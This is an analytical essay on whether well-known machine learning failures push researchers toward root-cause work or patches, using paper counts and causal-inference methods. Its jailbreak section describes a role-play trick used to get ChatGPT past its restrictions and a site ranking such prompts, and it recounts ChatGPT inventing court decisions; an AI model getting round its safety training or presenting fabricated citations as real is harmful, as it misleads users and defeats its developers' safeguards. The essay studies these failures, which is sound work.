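# How Publicized Machine Learning Failures Shift Research Between Root Causes and Patches

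## Failures, root causes and patches in four areas of machine learning

In machine learning, a program's behavior comes from fitting a model to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Nobody specifies in advance how the model will treat each input, so its faults often appear only after people have started using it, sometimes in front of a large audience. Researchers can then look for the cause of the failure or build a patch that stops the visible symptom. Both kinds of work have followed well-known failures in four areas: images altered to fool a classifier, scores that treat racial groups differently, false statements by language models, and user prompts that get chatbots to break their safety rules. It is less clear which kind of work prevails and whether publicity affects the outcome.

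A *publicized failure* is a fault in a machine learning system that became widely known through the press, a court case, users or a much-discussed paper. Its *root cause* is the feature of the data, training objective, model or deployment that produces the failure. Changing that feature removes the whole class of failures. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to improve, such as the share of images it labels correctly. A *patch* is a change that suppresses the observed failure, or lowers its measured rate, without changing what produces it. For example, if a chatbot gives out a dangerous recipe whenever a request contains a certain phrase, blocking the phrase is a patch, because the model can still produce the recipe and another phrase may well elicit it.

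### Cures and patches depend on the level of explanation

The standard teaching example of root cause analysis comes from a Toyota factory, where a machine had stopped and Taiichi Ohno kept asking why. His book on the Toyota Production System made the case famous, and Mark Graban, a manufacturing consultant, reviews the answers in Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026). An overload had blown a fuse. The overload came from a bearing that lacked lubrication because its pump was barely pumping. Metal scrap had worn the pump's shaft, and the scrap got in because the pump had no strainer.

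Replacing the fuse is a patch, since the machine will soon stop again. Replacing the shaft is better, but the machine will need repair again once enough scrap has collected. Ohno stopped at fitting a strainer, which should keep the shaft, pump, bearing and fuse sound. Graban calls the strainer mere "containment" until someone finds out why it was missing. In a variant of the story with a robot and a missing filter, Graban kept asking why. A worker had taken the filter to repair another robot because the stockroom had run out, and it had run out because the plant had set its reorder level too low.

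The definition of a root cause refers to a whole class of failures, so whether the strainer is a cure or a patch depends on which class somebody chooses. The strainer is a cure if the class is this pump wearing out on metal scrap. If the class includes every machine in the plant that runs without parts it needs, the strainer is only a patch, and the cure is a different reorder level.

The chain of questions has no natural stopping point either. Graban passes on a rule from Tracey Richardson, a former group leader at Toyota's Kentucky plant, to continue until a countermeasure would deal with the cause and every symptom above it, but to stop before the problem turns into a different one. In Richardson's example of going too far, the questions start with being late for work and end with the rotation of the Earth. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for investigating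 incidents at the department's facilities, requires analysts to go "beneath the surface", with rigor in proportion to the seriousness of the incident. Two sensible people could apply these rules of thumb and stop at different places. They would still agree that a new fuse is a shallower repair than a strainer, so people can rank fixes by depth without agreeing on where to stop.

Machine learning researchers also have to choose the level at which to fix a problem. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people who try to make a system fair often skip the question of whether it works at all. For instance, auditors of hiring software mainly check that the tool selects people from protected groups at 80% or more of the rate for the most-selected group, and rarely mention whether anyone validated its predictions. If the predictions are worthless, evening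 out the selection rates fixes the disparity but only patches the tool, which still sorts applicants by noise.

Raji and colleagues based their argument on 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, filtered from a crowdsourced list of over 800. Their categories range from tasks that no model could perform to capabilities that vendors overstated. Such a list shows that these failures happen, but it is weak evidence of how common they are because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

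### When to patch first

A patch can still be the right response. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers who keep its services running, advises them to ignore the instinct to hunt for the root cause during a major outage: "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority." They can divert traffic from the broken machines, drop some of it, or switch off subsystems to lighten the load.

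The same reasoning applies to a model that is hurting people now. Harm continues during an investigation, which may take years and may end at a cause that nobody can practically change. A patch that blocks most of the harm this week is worth having. Any drawback comes later, because the pressure to look further may disappear with the symptom, and a hasty patch can erase the conditions an investigator would have wanted to record. So whether a field full of patches is in trouble depends on whether anyone keeps looking for causes, and whether the people who build later fixes use the findings.

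### Four failures that drew attention

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image *x* that a neural network *f* (a model made of many layers of simple connected units) classified correctly, they searched for the closest image *x̃*, measured by the distance ‖*x* − *x̃*‖, such that *f*(*x̃*) ≠ *f*(*x*). They found such images by increasing the network's prediction error, and a person could hardly see the changes. The same changes could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, which suggested that the fault was not specific to one model.

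This laboratory finding involved no product failure or harm to anyone, and the people who noticed it were other researchers. A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the paper in November 2014, and the presenter's slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, also cover two related papers from the following month. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation, and sorts later work into attacks, defenses and "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

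*Algorithmic fairness* is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently, and of how to measure and correct this. A *bias mitigation method* changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured difference between groups. The best-known case is *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation that the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published on May 23, 2016. It examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. The score's overall error rate was roughly the same for Black and white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants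 had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labeled lower risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Part of the dispute, which mathematicians later took up, concerned the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. ProPublica also released its data, which became a common test set for new methods.

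The cause of the disparity is hard to identify. The 137 questions behind the scores don't include race, but they do cover a parent's imprisonment and friends' drug use. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told Angwin and colleagues that leaving out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, lowers accuracy. One could put the root cause in the questionnaire, in the decision to count new charges as new crimes, or in the social conditions behind the answers, and which fixes look like patches depends on where one puts it.

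A *hallucination* is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hallucinations reached the courts in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that struck his knee during a flight. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a document citing several court decisions that neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could find. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022, had generated these nonexistent decisions.

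Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, examined one of the invented cases, a supposed appeals court ruling called "Varghese". It carried a docket number and the names of real judges. It began with a claim over one man's death, switched without explanation to another man whom an airline had denied boarding, and cited other decisions that do not exist. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

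Castel blamed the lawyers, who had not checked the citations and had then stood by them for weeks. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm, and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. According to *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, a note on the order by the law firm Steptoe, Castel gave the publicity the case had already received as one reason for not going further. For a court, a lawyer's failure to check is an adequate root cause, and checking keeps invented cases out of the record. Castel did not need to explain why a language model invents citations, which is a question about its data and training.

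A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training was meant to prevent. In safety training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. Users discovered jailbreaks themselves. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a Reddit user described how to get around its restrictions by having it play a character who had none. The post rose to the top of the ChatGPT forum, and other users copied and extended the trick, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures.

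By the following April, these users had a website where they posted jailbreak prompts and voted on how well they worked (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). OpenAI told Metz that it encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do, though it may suspend or ban those who persist in breaking its rules. It also said that its new model, GPT-4, had stronger restrictions. One well-known role-play prompt seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed the cause of the older model's failures or had trained the new one against prompts already in circulation. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicted "sort of a race" in which some jailbreaks stop working and users find new ones, which is roughly what one would expect if the fixes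 were patches.

The four triggers differed in kind and reached different people. Readers of Szegedy and colleagues could try the experiment themselves. ProPublica's story put a company on the defensive and gave critics of risk scores a set of numbers. Castel's order was a warning to lawyers. The jailbreaks put pressure directly on the firm that could change the model. The research that followed probably differed too. But because each area has only one main trigger, a difference between, say, fairness research and adversarial examples research could come from the kind of trigger or from the subject itself, and comparing the areas is not enough to show which.

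### Three hypotheses about what follows

An optimist would expect a field to converge on understanding after a publicized failure, with researchers accumulating explanations and using them in later fixes. A pessimist would expect it to converge on patches, with fixes and test scores multiplying while explanations go unused. Both kinds of work could also grow together in separate groups, each with its own conferences and idea of progress.

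These hypotheses make different predictions about how fixes perform and which researchers read whose work. A *benchmark* is a shared dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. In an *adaptive evaluation*, someone who knows how a defense works designs a test to defeat it. A patch fitted to a benchmark can score well there and perform far worse under adaptive evaluation, but the same can happen to an honest attempt at the root cause that got the cause wrong.

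| Hypothesis | Explanations | Later fixes | Under adaptive evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on understanding | Accumulate, as researchers discard the weak ones | Rely on the surviving explanations | More and more fixes hold up |
| Convergence on patches | Attract few followers | Multiply, along with benchmark scores | Fixes keep breaking |
| Separate growth | Accumulate within one group | Multiply within another, with few links across | Fixes keep breaking, sometimes in ways that an existing explanation predicted |

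Counting papers can't show whether research converged on understanding or whether explanations and fixes grew separately. *Bibliometrics*, the statistical study of publications, their topics and their citations, might show that both became more numerous, but that would fit either possibility equally well. To tell them apart, one has to establish whether the people who designed a fix would have built something else if they had never read the explanation. A citation in the introduction is weak evidence that they would.

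Convergence on patches and separate growth are even harder to tell apart, because in both cases the people building fixes ignore the explanations. Explanatory work thrives elsewhere only under separate growth. In that case, someone needs to bring the existing knowledge to the people building fixes, whereas under convergence someone first has to produce it. Which pattern holds may differ among the four areas and could also depend on when one looks, since a field might spend five years on patches and then turn to causes.

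### Why timing alone cannot show a cause

A rise in fairness papers after ProPublica's May 2016 report on COMPAS would not by itself show that the report caused it, though researchers often credit it. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* that cases of disparate outcomes "spurred" the focus on algorithmic fairness, and they name COMPAS as one of the most notable. They add that many of the field's definitions of fairness have roots in educational testing models from the 1960s and 70s.

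Concern about risk scores in particular was building before the story ran. Angwin and colleagues mention a 2014 warning by Eric Holder, then U.S. Attorney General, that the scores might be injecting bias into the courts, and coverage by three news organizations in 2015. Google also faced an outcry that year over racist labels in its Photos app. The day after ProPublica published its story, mathbabe's *ProPublica report* (2016) pointed out that a forthcoming book, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, already featured recidivism scores. A rise in papers after 2016 could simply continue a rise that began earlier.

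A shared cause can produce the same pattern. ChatGPT's release came before both the Reddit post and the filing in Mata's case. It gave researchers a new system to study and millions of people a reason to care how it behaved. Papers on hallucination and jailbreaks would probably have multiplied in 2023 even if Schwartz had checked every citation. Adversarial examples have a similar history. Szegedy and colleagues were writing just after neural networks had reached record performance in speech and image recognition, and that performance alone was starting to draw more people to work on neural networks.

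The before-and-after comparison has another defect for adversarial examples, because the triggering event was a research paper that introduced the term one would now search for. A count of papers using that term must therefore start near zero. Delays make the comparison harder to interpret in all four areas. Research takes months or years, so a paper published a month after a scandal was probably under way before it, and a paper inspired by the scandal may appear long after news coverage has declined.

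To say that a failure *caused* a shift, we need an estimate of what researchers would have done without the publicity. That estimate could come from a comparable topic that had no scandal, or from a burst of publicity that arose for reasons unrelated to what researchers were already doing. Even a good estimate would give only the size of the shift, so someone would still have to read the papers to learn whether the extra work went into root causes or patches.

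## Paper counts before and after the failures

Research in all four areas grew after the failures that made them well known, in some cases more than tenfold. Much of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because machine learning was expanding and many researchers moved to language models from late 2022. Even when the counts are adjusted for this, hallucination and security grew relative to most other topics in language model research, while bias kept roughly the same position. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a single failure on any of these numbers.

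### Adversarial examples: from about 1,000 papers to 13,697

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in December 2013. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) wrote a reading guide to the subject. By its last update, in November 2019, the guide linked to an unfiltered list of "1000+" papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by a Waseda University research group that has continued the list.

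These dates split the history into two periods of just under six years each. "1000+" is vague, but even if the list held 1,900 papers in November 2019, researchers added more than six times as many in the second period as in the first. Two counts can't show when growth sped up. The list also mixes attacks with defenses, so its length doesn't show whether researchers were looking for causes or building patches.

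The length of such a list depends on how papers are selected. Lorenz (2024), who keeps a similar list, includes any paper that focuses on adversarial examples or uses them extensively, and warns that some may be missing. The Waseda group selects new papers with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. A jump in the count after September 2025 could therefore come from the change in selection method.

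The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning, a broader subject that also includes attacks such as tampering with training data. Chinese organizations contributed to 8,984 articles between 2019 and 2024, or 27% of the world total, which implies roughly 33,000 articles worldwide. Over those years, output rose 105% in China and 395% in India but fell 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany.

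Researchers everywhere could read Szegedy and colleagues' paper as soon as it appeared, so the paper alone can't explain such different national trends five to ten years later. The general growth of Chinese and Indian computer science probably explains more. American researchers may also have started earlier and moved on sooner. If American machine learning research was growing at the time, as seems likely, the subject's share of it fell by more than 9%.

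### Reviews disagree about when fairness research grew

If ProPublica's 2016 story on COMPAS redirected researchers, the number of papers on criminal risk scores should have grown faster than the rest of fairness research. Lenders and Oloo (2024) come close to checking this in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They searched two databases, one of them mostly legal, and the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences. After screening 6,027 results, they kept 1,570 papers from computer science and law. They labeled each paper's field of application, if it had one, by hand from the title and abstract.

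Papers about a specific field, such as health or hiring, rose from 12% of the total in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Lenders and Oloo describe a notable rise in papers on criminal risk assessment in the years after ProPublica's story. They also saw more interest in employment after news broke in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favored men. Growth in each subject after a related scandal is stronger evidence that publicized failures influence research than growth in fairness research overall, because a general boom would not be concentrated in those subjects. Still, courts and hiring are obvious places to study discrimination, and researchers may have been turning to them already.

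The labels also hide what may have been the story's largest effect. Many researchers tested new bias mitigation methods on the data that ProPublica had released. Lenders and Oloo did not label such a paper as criminal justice unless its abstract described something beyond the usual test, such as consulting experts on the courts. So if the story led a computer scientist to test a new method on the COMPAS data, the resulting paper would usually have no field label.

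Other reviews give different dates for the growth of the field as a whole. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023) covers 97 papers, the earliest from 2009, with a gradual rise from 2013 and a sharp one in 2018. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, found gradual growth from 2015 to 2021 among 692 papers. The number of papers per year rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023 and reached 156 in 2025.

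Research is slow enough that a delay from ProPublica's story to 2018 is plausible. But conferences devoted to fairness also began around 2018, and each one added papers for reviewers to find. The jump in 2022 and 2023 came too late to be a direct response to ProPublica. Shrestha and colleagues point out that it coincided with the wide adoption of language models and came from papers on general fairness and on language models, while output on health held steady. Their set is less than half the size of Lenders and Oloo's even though it covers later years, so the two teams may disagree about dates partly because they chose different papers.

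### How one team counted papers on the limitations of language models

The most useful numbers on hallucination and jailbreaks come from *LLLMs* (short for "limitations of large language models") by Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025). They collected almost 250,000 papers dated January 2022 to March 2025. About 227,000 came from four arXiv categories, and the rest from leading outlets for language research and one general machine learning conference.

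The researchers first kept only the 64,110 papers with at least one of 90 keywords in the title or abstract. They chose the keywords by comparing papers that were clearly about language models with papers that weren't, and looking for terms that were far more common in one group. Llama-3.1-70b, a language model from Meta, then rated each abstract from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (entirely about their limitations). The researchers counted the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher as limitation papers.

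Finally, they sorted these papers by topic in two ways. One method groups papers with similar content and puts each paper in at most one group. The other, called LlooM, has a language model judge whether each paper fits each topic, so a paper can count toward several topics. Most of the trends they report come from LlooM.

To check Llama's ratings, the team had people rate 445 abstracts on the same scale. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Llama agreed with the human raters nearly as closely (0.74) as they agreed with each other (0.75). However, one master's student rated 195 of the abstracts alone, and Llama more often overstated than understated how much an abstract discussed limitations.

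The sorting by topic is less reliable. On arXiv papers, people agreed only moderately with LlooM's labels, and not much more with each other. The two methods also give different results for some trends. Both show hallucination papers rising as a share of limitation papers on arXiv, but the rise is statistically significant under only one method. The share of papers on bias falls significantly under LlooM and stays flat under the other method.

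### Counts and shares

Kostikova and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2025, language model papers grew more than fivefold in the conference set and nearly eightfold on arXiv, as a share of all the papers they collected. They also report that limitation papers grew by a factor of over 12 in the conference set and 28 on arXiv, but it is unclear from their wording whether these figures refer to counts or shares.

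The 28-fold increase in limitation papers is probably an increase in their share of all arXiv papers. Language model papers grew nearly eightfold as a share of the total, and the fraction of them about limitations rose from about 10% in early 2022 to about a third in 2025. Multiplying the two increases gives about 26, which is close to 28. The total number of papers also grew, from an average of about 13,200 a quarter in 2022 to 22,800 in the first quarter of 2025, so the raw count of limitation papers would have grown more than 40-fold.

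A raw count of papers combines several kinds of growth. On arXiv, hallucination papers rose from 1.28% of language model papers in 2022 to 4.64% in 2024, while the number of papers that passed the keyword filter rose from 5,726 to 27,700. Multiplying each share by that year's total gives roughly 73 hallucination papers in 2022 and 1,285 in 2024, a 17.5-fold increase.

That increase is the product of three others. The four arXiv categories as a whole grew by a factor of 1.63. Within them, the share of papers that passed the filter grew by a factor of 2.97, as researchers turned to language models. Within language model research, the share on hallucination grew by a factor of 3.62:

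1.63 × 2.97 × 3.62 ≈ 17.5

Dividing the growth in hallucination papers by the growth in language model research (17.5 ÷ 4.84) leaves the last factor. It is the only one of the three that reflects a choice of hallucination over other problems with language models. The same calculation for security and bias gives very different pictures:

| Topic on arXiv | Papers in 2022 | Papers in 2024 | Growth in papers | Growth in share of language model papers |
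|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 73 | 1,285 | 17.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Security risks | 60 | 1,047 | 17.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Bias and fairness | 214 | 1,177 | 5.5 times | 1.1 times |

The paper counts are estimates and probably somewhat too high, because Llama later rated about a fifth of the arXiv papers that passed the filter as not about language models. The growth in shares doesn't depend on these counts, since Kostikova and colleagues report the shares directly.

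Papers on bias fell from a peak near 25% of limitation papers to about 13%. Depending on the measure, then, research on bias in language models grew more than fivefold, barely changed, or nearly halved. The number of papers measures how much work exists. A share is better for judging whether researchers chose bias over other problems, but it can fall just because another topic became popular.

Dividing by the growth of language model research can also understate the effect of publicity. If news about a chatbot's failures brought new people into the field, some of them would have worked on other topics, such as reasoning or computing costs. The publicity would then have increased the total number of papers as well as the number about those failures.

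### Hallucination and security against other topics

Kostikova and colleagues tracked 15 topics on arXiv between 2022 and 2024. Hallucination and security gained the most as a share of language model papers, and bias gained less than all but one other topic. We would expect roughly this pattern if publicity affects what researchers study, since invented court cases and jailbreaks were in the news during those years and the COMPAS story was old.

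The pattern is weaker in the conference papers, where security and multimodality (the difficulty models have combining text with images) each grew 2.9-fold as a share of language model papers. Problems with long documents grew about 2.5-fold, more than hallucination, which grew 2.3-fold. Neither multimodality nor long documents had a scandal comparable to the invented court cases. New models that could accept images and longer texts gave researchers reason to study both, and new chatbots may also have given them reason to study hallucination.

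The timing doesn't settle the question either, because too many events happened within a few months to separate their effects. Most of the rise in hallucination's share on arXiv came between 2022 and 2023, when it went from 1.28% to 4.14%, and it reached 4.64% in 2024. Kostikova and colleagues see a shift around the second quarter of 2023, after which the shares of most topics became steadier, and they connect it with the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models. Judge Castel also sanctioned Mata's lawyers in that quarter.

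The security figures are also only a rough measure of jailbreak research, because the topic includes other attacks, such as backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training). In the arXiv security group that the other sorting method produced, the keyword "jailbreak" covered only 16% of the papers.

### When the search terms change meaning

All of these counts depend on words, and the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In computer vision around 2000, it meant a useful technique in which a program invented extra pixels to sharpen a blurry image. By 2017, researchers were describing translation systems whose output read well but had nothing to do with the original text, and this kind of error later became the word's main meaning.

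*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) searched 14 databases and collected 333 definitions of AI hallucination, which were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. It found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT's release. Venkit and colleagues' 2024 audit of 103 papers also found that researchers use the term inconsistently.

A change in terminology like this can distort a growth curve in both directions. A search for "hallucination" will pick up old papers about sharpening images, which makes the early numbers too high. It will also miss old papers in which researchers called language models' false statements "factual errors" or "unfaithful" output, which makes the early numbers too low. If researchers then switch to the popular word without changing what they study, part of the apparent growth will be relabeling.

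Where to search matters at least as much. In Scopus, a large database of research papers, Maleki and colleagues got 1,445 results for AI hallucination when they searched all fields, 483 when they searched titles, abstracts and introductions, and 49 when they searched only abstracts. In PubMed, a medical database, two versions of the query returned 103 and 3 papers. A growth curve can still be accurate if the same query misses the same fraction of papers every year, but that is unlikely while the vocabulary is changing.

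Kostikova and colleagues face a version of this problem, since their 90 keywords include "hallucination" and "jailbreak." A paper that used either word could pass the filter, while a paper that described the same fault in different language needed another keyword. They acknowledge that they may undercount limitations described in non-standard terms. Their later steps help somewhat, because LlooM assigns the hallucination topic to passages that mention inaccurate or fabricated output, even if they don't use the word. But LlooM cannot recover a paper that the keyword filter has already removed.

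Fairness has the opposite problem, because its most natural search term is too common. Lenders and Oloo began with phrases such as "bias in Machine Learning" but dropped them because bias is also a purely mathematical term and the search returned too many papers. Dropping them presumably excluded some fairness papers. A search for "adversarial examples" can miss papers that use the term "evasion attacks" instead. Carlini treats the two as the same subject, and the guide's first recommendation has "evasion attacks" in its title.

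One remedy would be to choose one definition of the fault, draw a random sample of papers from each year, and have people read them instead of searching for keywords. The sample would have to be large, because only about 1% of language model papers on arXiv in 2022 were about hallucination.

### Isolating the effect of one event

Better counts would still leave open what caused the growth. One standard method is an *interrupted time series*, in which researchers estimate the trend before an event, project it forward, and measure how far the later numbers depart from it. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) applies the method to the style of scientific writing before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with this equation:

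*yₜ* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*Iₜ* + β₃*Tₜ* + εₜ

In a study of one publicized failure, *yₜ* could be the number of papers on the topic in month *t*. *Iₜ* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and *Tₜ* is the number of months since the event. Then β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly growth before the event, β₂ is any immediate jump, β₃ is any lasting change in the rate of growth, and εₜ is random variation. Because papers inspired by a scandal take time to appear, a real response should show up mainly in β₃. A large immediate jump would more likely come from authors who added a fashionable word to a nearly finished paper.

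This equation cannot separate the scandal's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. Doing so requires a comparison topic that resembles the scandal's topic in every important way but had no scandal. A simple approach is to let *yₜ* be the logarithm of the ratio between the two topics' monthly counts. Anything that multiplies both counts equally, such as a general boom in machine learning, then cancels out. The equation now estimates the scandal's effect, provided the ratio would otherwise have kept to its earlier trend.

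The comparison topic also has to be one that the event did not affect. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares articles by authors at two groups of institutions before and after ChatGPT. Since both groups could use ChatGPT, the paper does not treat the difference between them as ChatGPT's effect. Comparing research on hallucination with research on long documents has the same problem, because ChatGPT's release affected both topics.

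*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) is perhaps the closest attempt at such a comparison in AI research, though it studies a success. In 2012 a deep neural network greatly improved on earlier results in an image recognition contest. Ochiai and Matsuo compared papers about neural networks with all other papers at leading AI conferences, for 2007–2011 and 2013–2017. They used *difference-in-differences*, which here means subtracting the change among the other papers from the change among the neural network papers. They estimated that deep learning raised publication, in relative terms, by 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing.

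Those estimates rely on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Ochiai and Matsuo tested for parallel trends from 2002 to 2011, and every field except classical AI failed, including both fields with the large effects. Their method would also count a researcher's switch from another topic to neural networks twice, because the switch would add a paper to one group and take one away from the other.

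*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a stronger comparison. It uses a *synthetic control*, a mix of other arXiv subject areas weighted so that their combined growth closely matched that of mathematics up to the end of 2025. The mix predicted 42,113 mathematics entries for January to August 2026, and the actual number was 47,127, or 11.9% more. The gap had never reached 2% in the previous four years. The same method found no gap as large, relative to the earlier fit, in 14 other subject areas. With only 15 areas to compare, though, mathematics would rank first by chance one time in 15.

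So the method works on paper counts, but no published study seems to have applied it, or an interrupted time series with a comparison topic, to a publicized machine learning failure. Three of the four areas would be poor candidates, because adversarial examples have hardly any earlier trend to project, and for hallucination and jailbreaks it would be hard to find a comparison topic unaffected by the surge in language model research.

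ProPublica's COMPAS story is more promising, because it has an exact date and several years of fairness research came before it. Even so, a change in the research at the expected time would not be enough to show that the story caused it. *Change-point analysis of textual data* (2026) finds abrupt changes in the wording of 68,542 abstracts from one of arXiv's machine learning categories in October 2016 and around February 2018. The first came five months after ProPublica's story, and the second coincides with the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held in New York that month. Someone looking for the story's influence could easily attribute both changes to it. The paper instead associates them with the expansion of deep learning and the merging of statistics with data science, and warns against treating even those links as causal.

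A more convincing test would compare papers on fairness in criminal risk scores with papers on fairness in lending, which poses similar mathematical problems. The dataset that Lenders and Oloo released has labels for both criminal justice and finance. But it dates papers only by year, and someone would have to find the methods papers that used the COMPAS data. ProPublica's story may also have encouraged work on lending, in which case the comparison would understate the story's effect.

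## How publicity, funding and conferences move researchers

Studies of other sciences come closer to isolating the effects of publicity and money than any work yet on machine learning. They suggest that press coverage brings research more citations, that scientists who switch to topics far from their earlier work usually have less influence, and that paying them to change topics even slightly is expensive. The evidence on machine learning is mainly records of when funders and conference organizers acted and what they asked for. Most of them acted years after the failures became known, and they asked for explanations as well as fixes.

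### A newspaper strike as a test of publicity

Journalists tend to pick studies that look important, and other scientists would cite many of those studies anyway, so a high citation count for research in the news doesn't show that the coverage had any effect. *Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community* (Phillips et al., 1991) addressed this problem by comparing articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the *New York Times* had covered with similar articles that it had not. The covered articles received 72.8% more citations in the first year after publication.

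They then looked at 1978, when a strike kept the Times from its readers for three months. *Why a Resource Like NutritionFacts.org Is So Necessary* recounts that the newspaper kept printing copies but couldn't sell them. Its staff still picked out the journal articles they considered worthy, according to a press release from UC San Diego. Those articles did not collect extra citations, though they should have if the Times had only been good at spotting important research.

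Phillips considered the alternative explanation disproved. That is a little strong, because three months of a weekly journal is only about a dozen issues, and a modest selection effect could go unnoticed in so few articles. But if selection accounted for most of the 73% advantage, it would be odd for that advantage to vanish in exactly those weeks.

The study measured citations, though, and a scientist can cite a newsworthy paper without changing what they work on. It also concerned medical researchers in the 1970s, who may have learned about a study from their newspaper, whereas machine learning researchers can read a paper like Szegedy and colleagues' the day it appears online. Press coverage may matter more for failures outside research, such as the invented citations in Mata's lawsuit, because researchers might otherwise never hear of them.

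### What researchers lose by changing subject

Suppose publicity does persuade researchers to change subject. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied how such moves turn out, using millions of papers and patents. They compared the journals that each new paper cited with the journals its author had cited before. If **r** lists how often the new paper cites each journal and **p** does the same for the earlier work, the size of the move is

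pivot = 1 − (**r** · **p**) / (‖**r**‖ ‖**p**‖)

The pivot is 0 when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier work, and 1 when there is no overlap. Hill and colleagues found that about 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest.

Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay, since those whose work is going badly have more reason to leave. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at outside events that gave researchers a reason to move, including COVID-19. Scientists from many fields began studying the virus in 2020, and papers about it were cited unusually often. Even among those papers, the ones by authors who had moved far from their earlier work had less impact than the ones by authors who had stayed closer to it.

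In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data in an earlier version of the paper but saw other possible explanations for its findings, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and wanted more on the benefits of pivoting.

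Those benefits matter here because citations are a poor measure of whether someone found a root cause. A newcomer from computer security might notice a weakness that specialists had missed and still get few citations from them. But newcomers who don't know the existing explanations are probably more likely to build a patch, or to reinvent one that has already failed. The pivot penalty doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

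### The price of redirecting a scientist

Funders can also try to move researchers directly. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what this costs at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists can propose their own topics, but the NIH also sets aside money for topics it chooses and publishes requests for applications. Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each request with each scientist's earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare terms they shared, and then checked who applied.

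It would be misleading just to compare requests that offered more money with requests that offered less, because a larger sum also attracts more rivals. Myers allowed for this by modeling scientist *i*'s expected payoff from entering competition *j*:

*Vᵢⱼ* = *W*(*s*, *p*, *n*, *X*, *ξ*) − *C*(*X*, *s*, *ξ*)

*W* is the expected revenue and *C* is the cost of entering. *s* is the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, *p* is the money offered, and *n* is the expected number of competitors. *X* covers other features that Myers could observe, such as the year, and *ξ* covers whatever else the scientist cares about. Given estimates of how *s* and *p* affect entry, one can calculate how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

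Shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small shift. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

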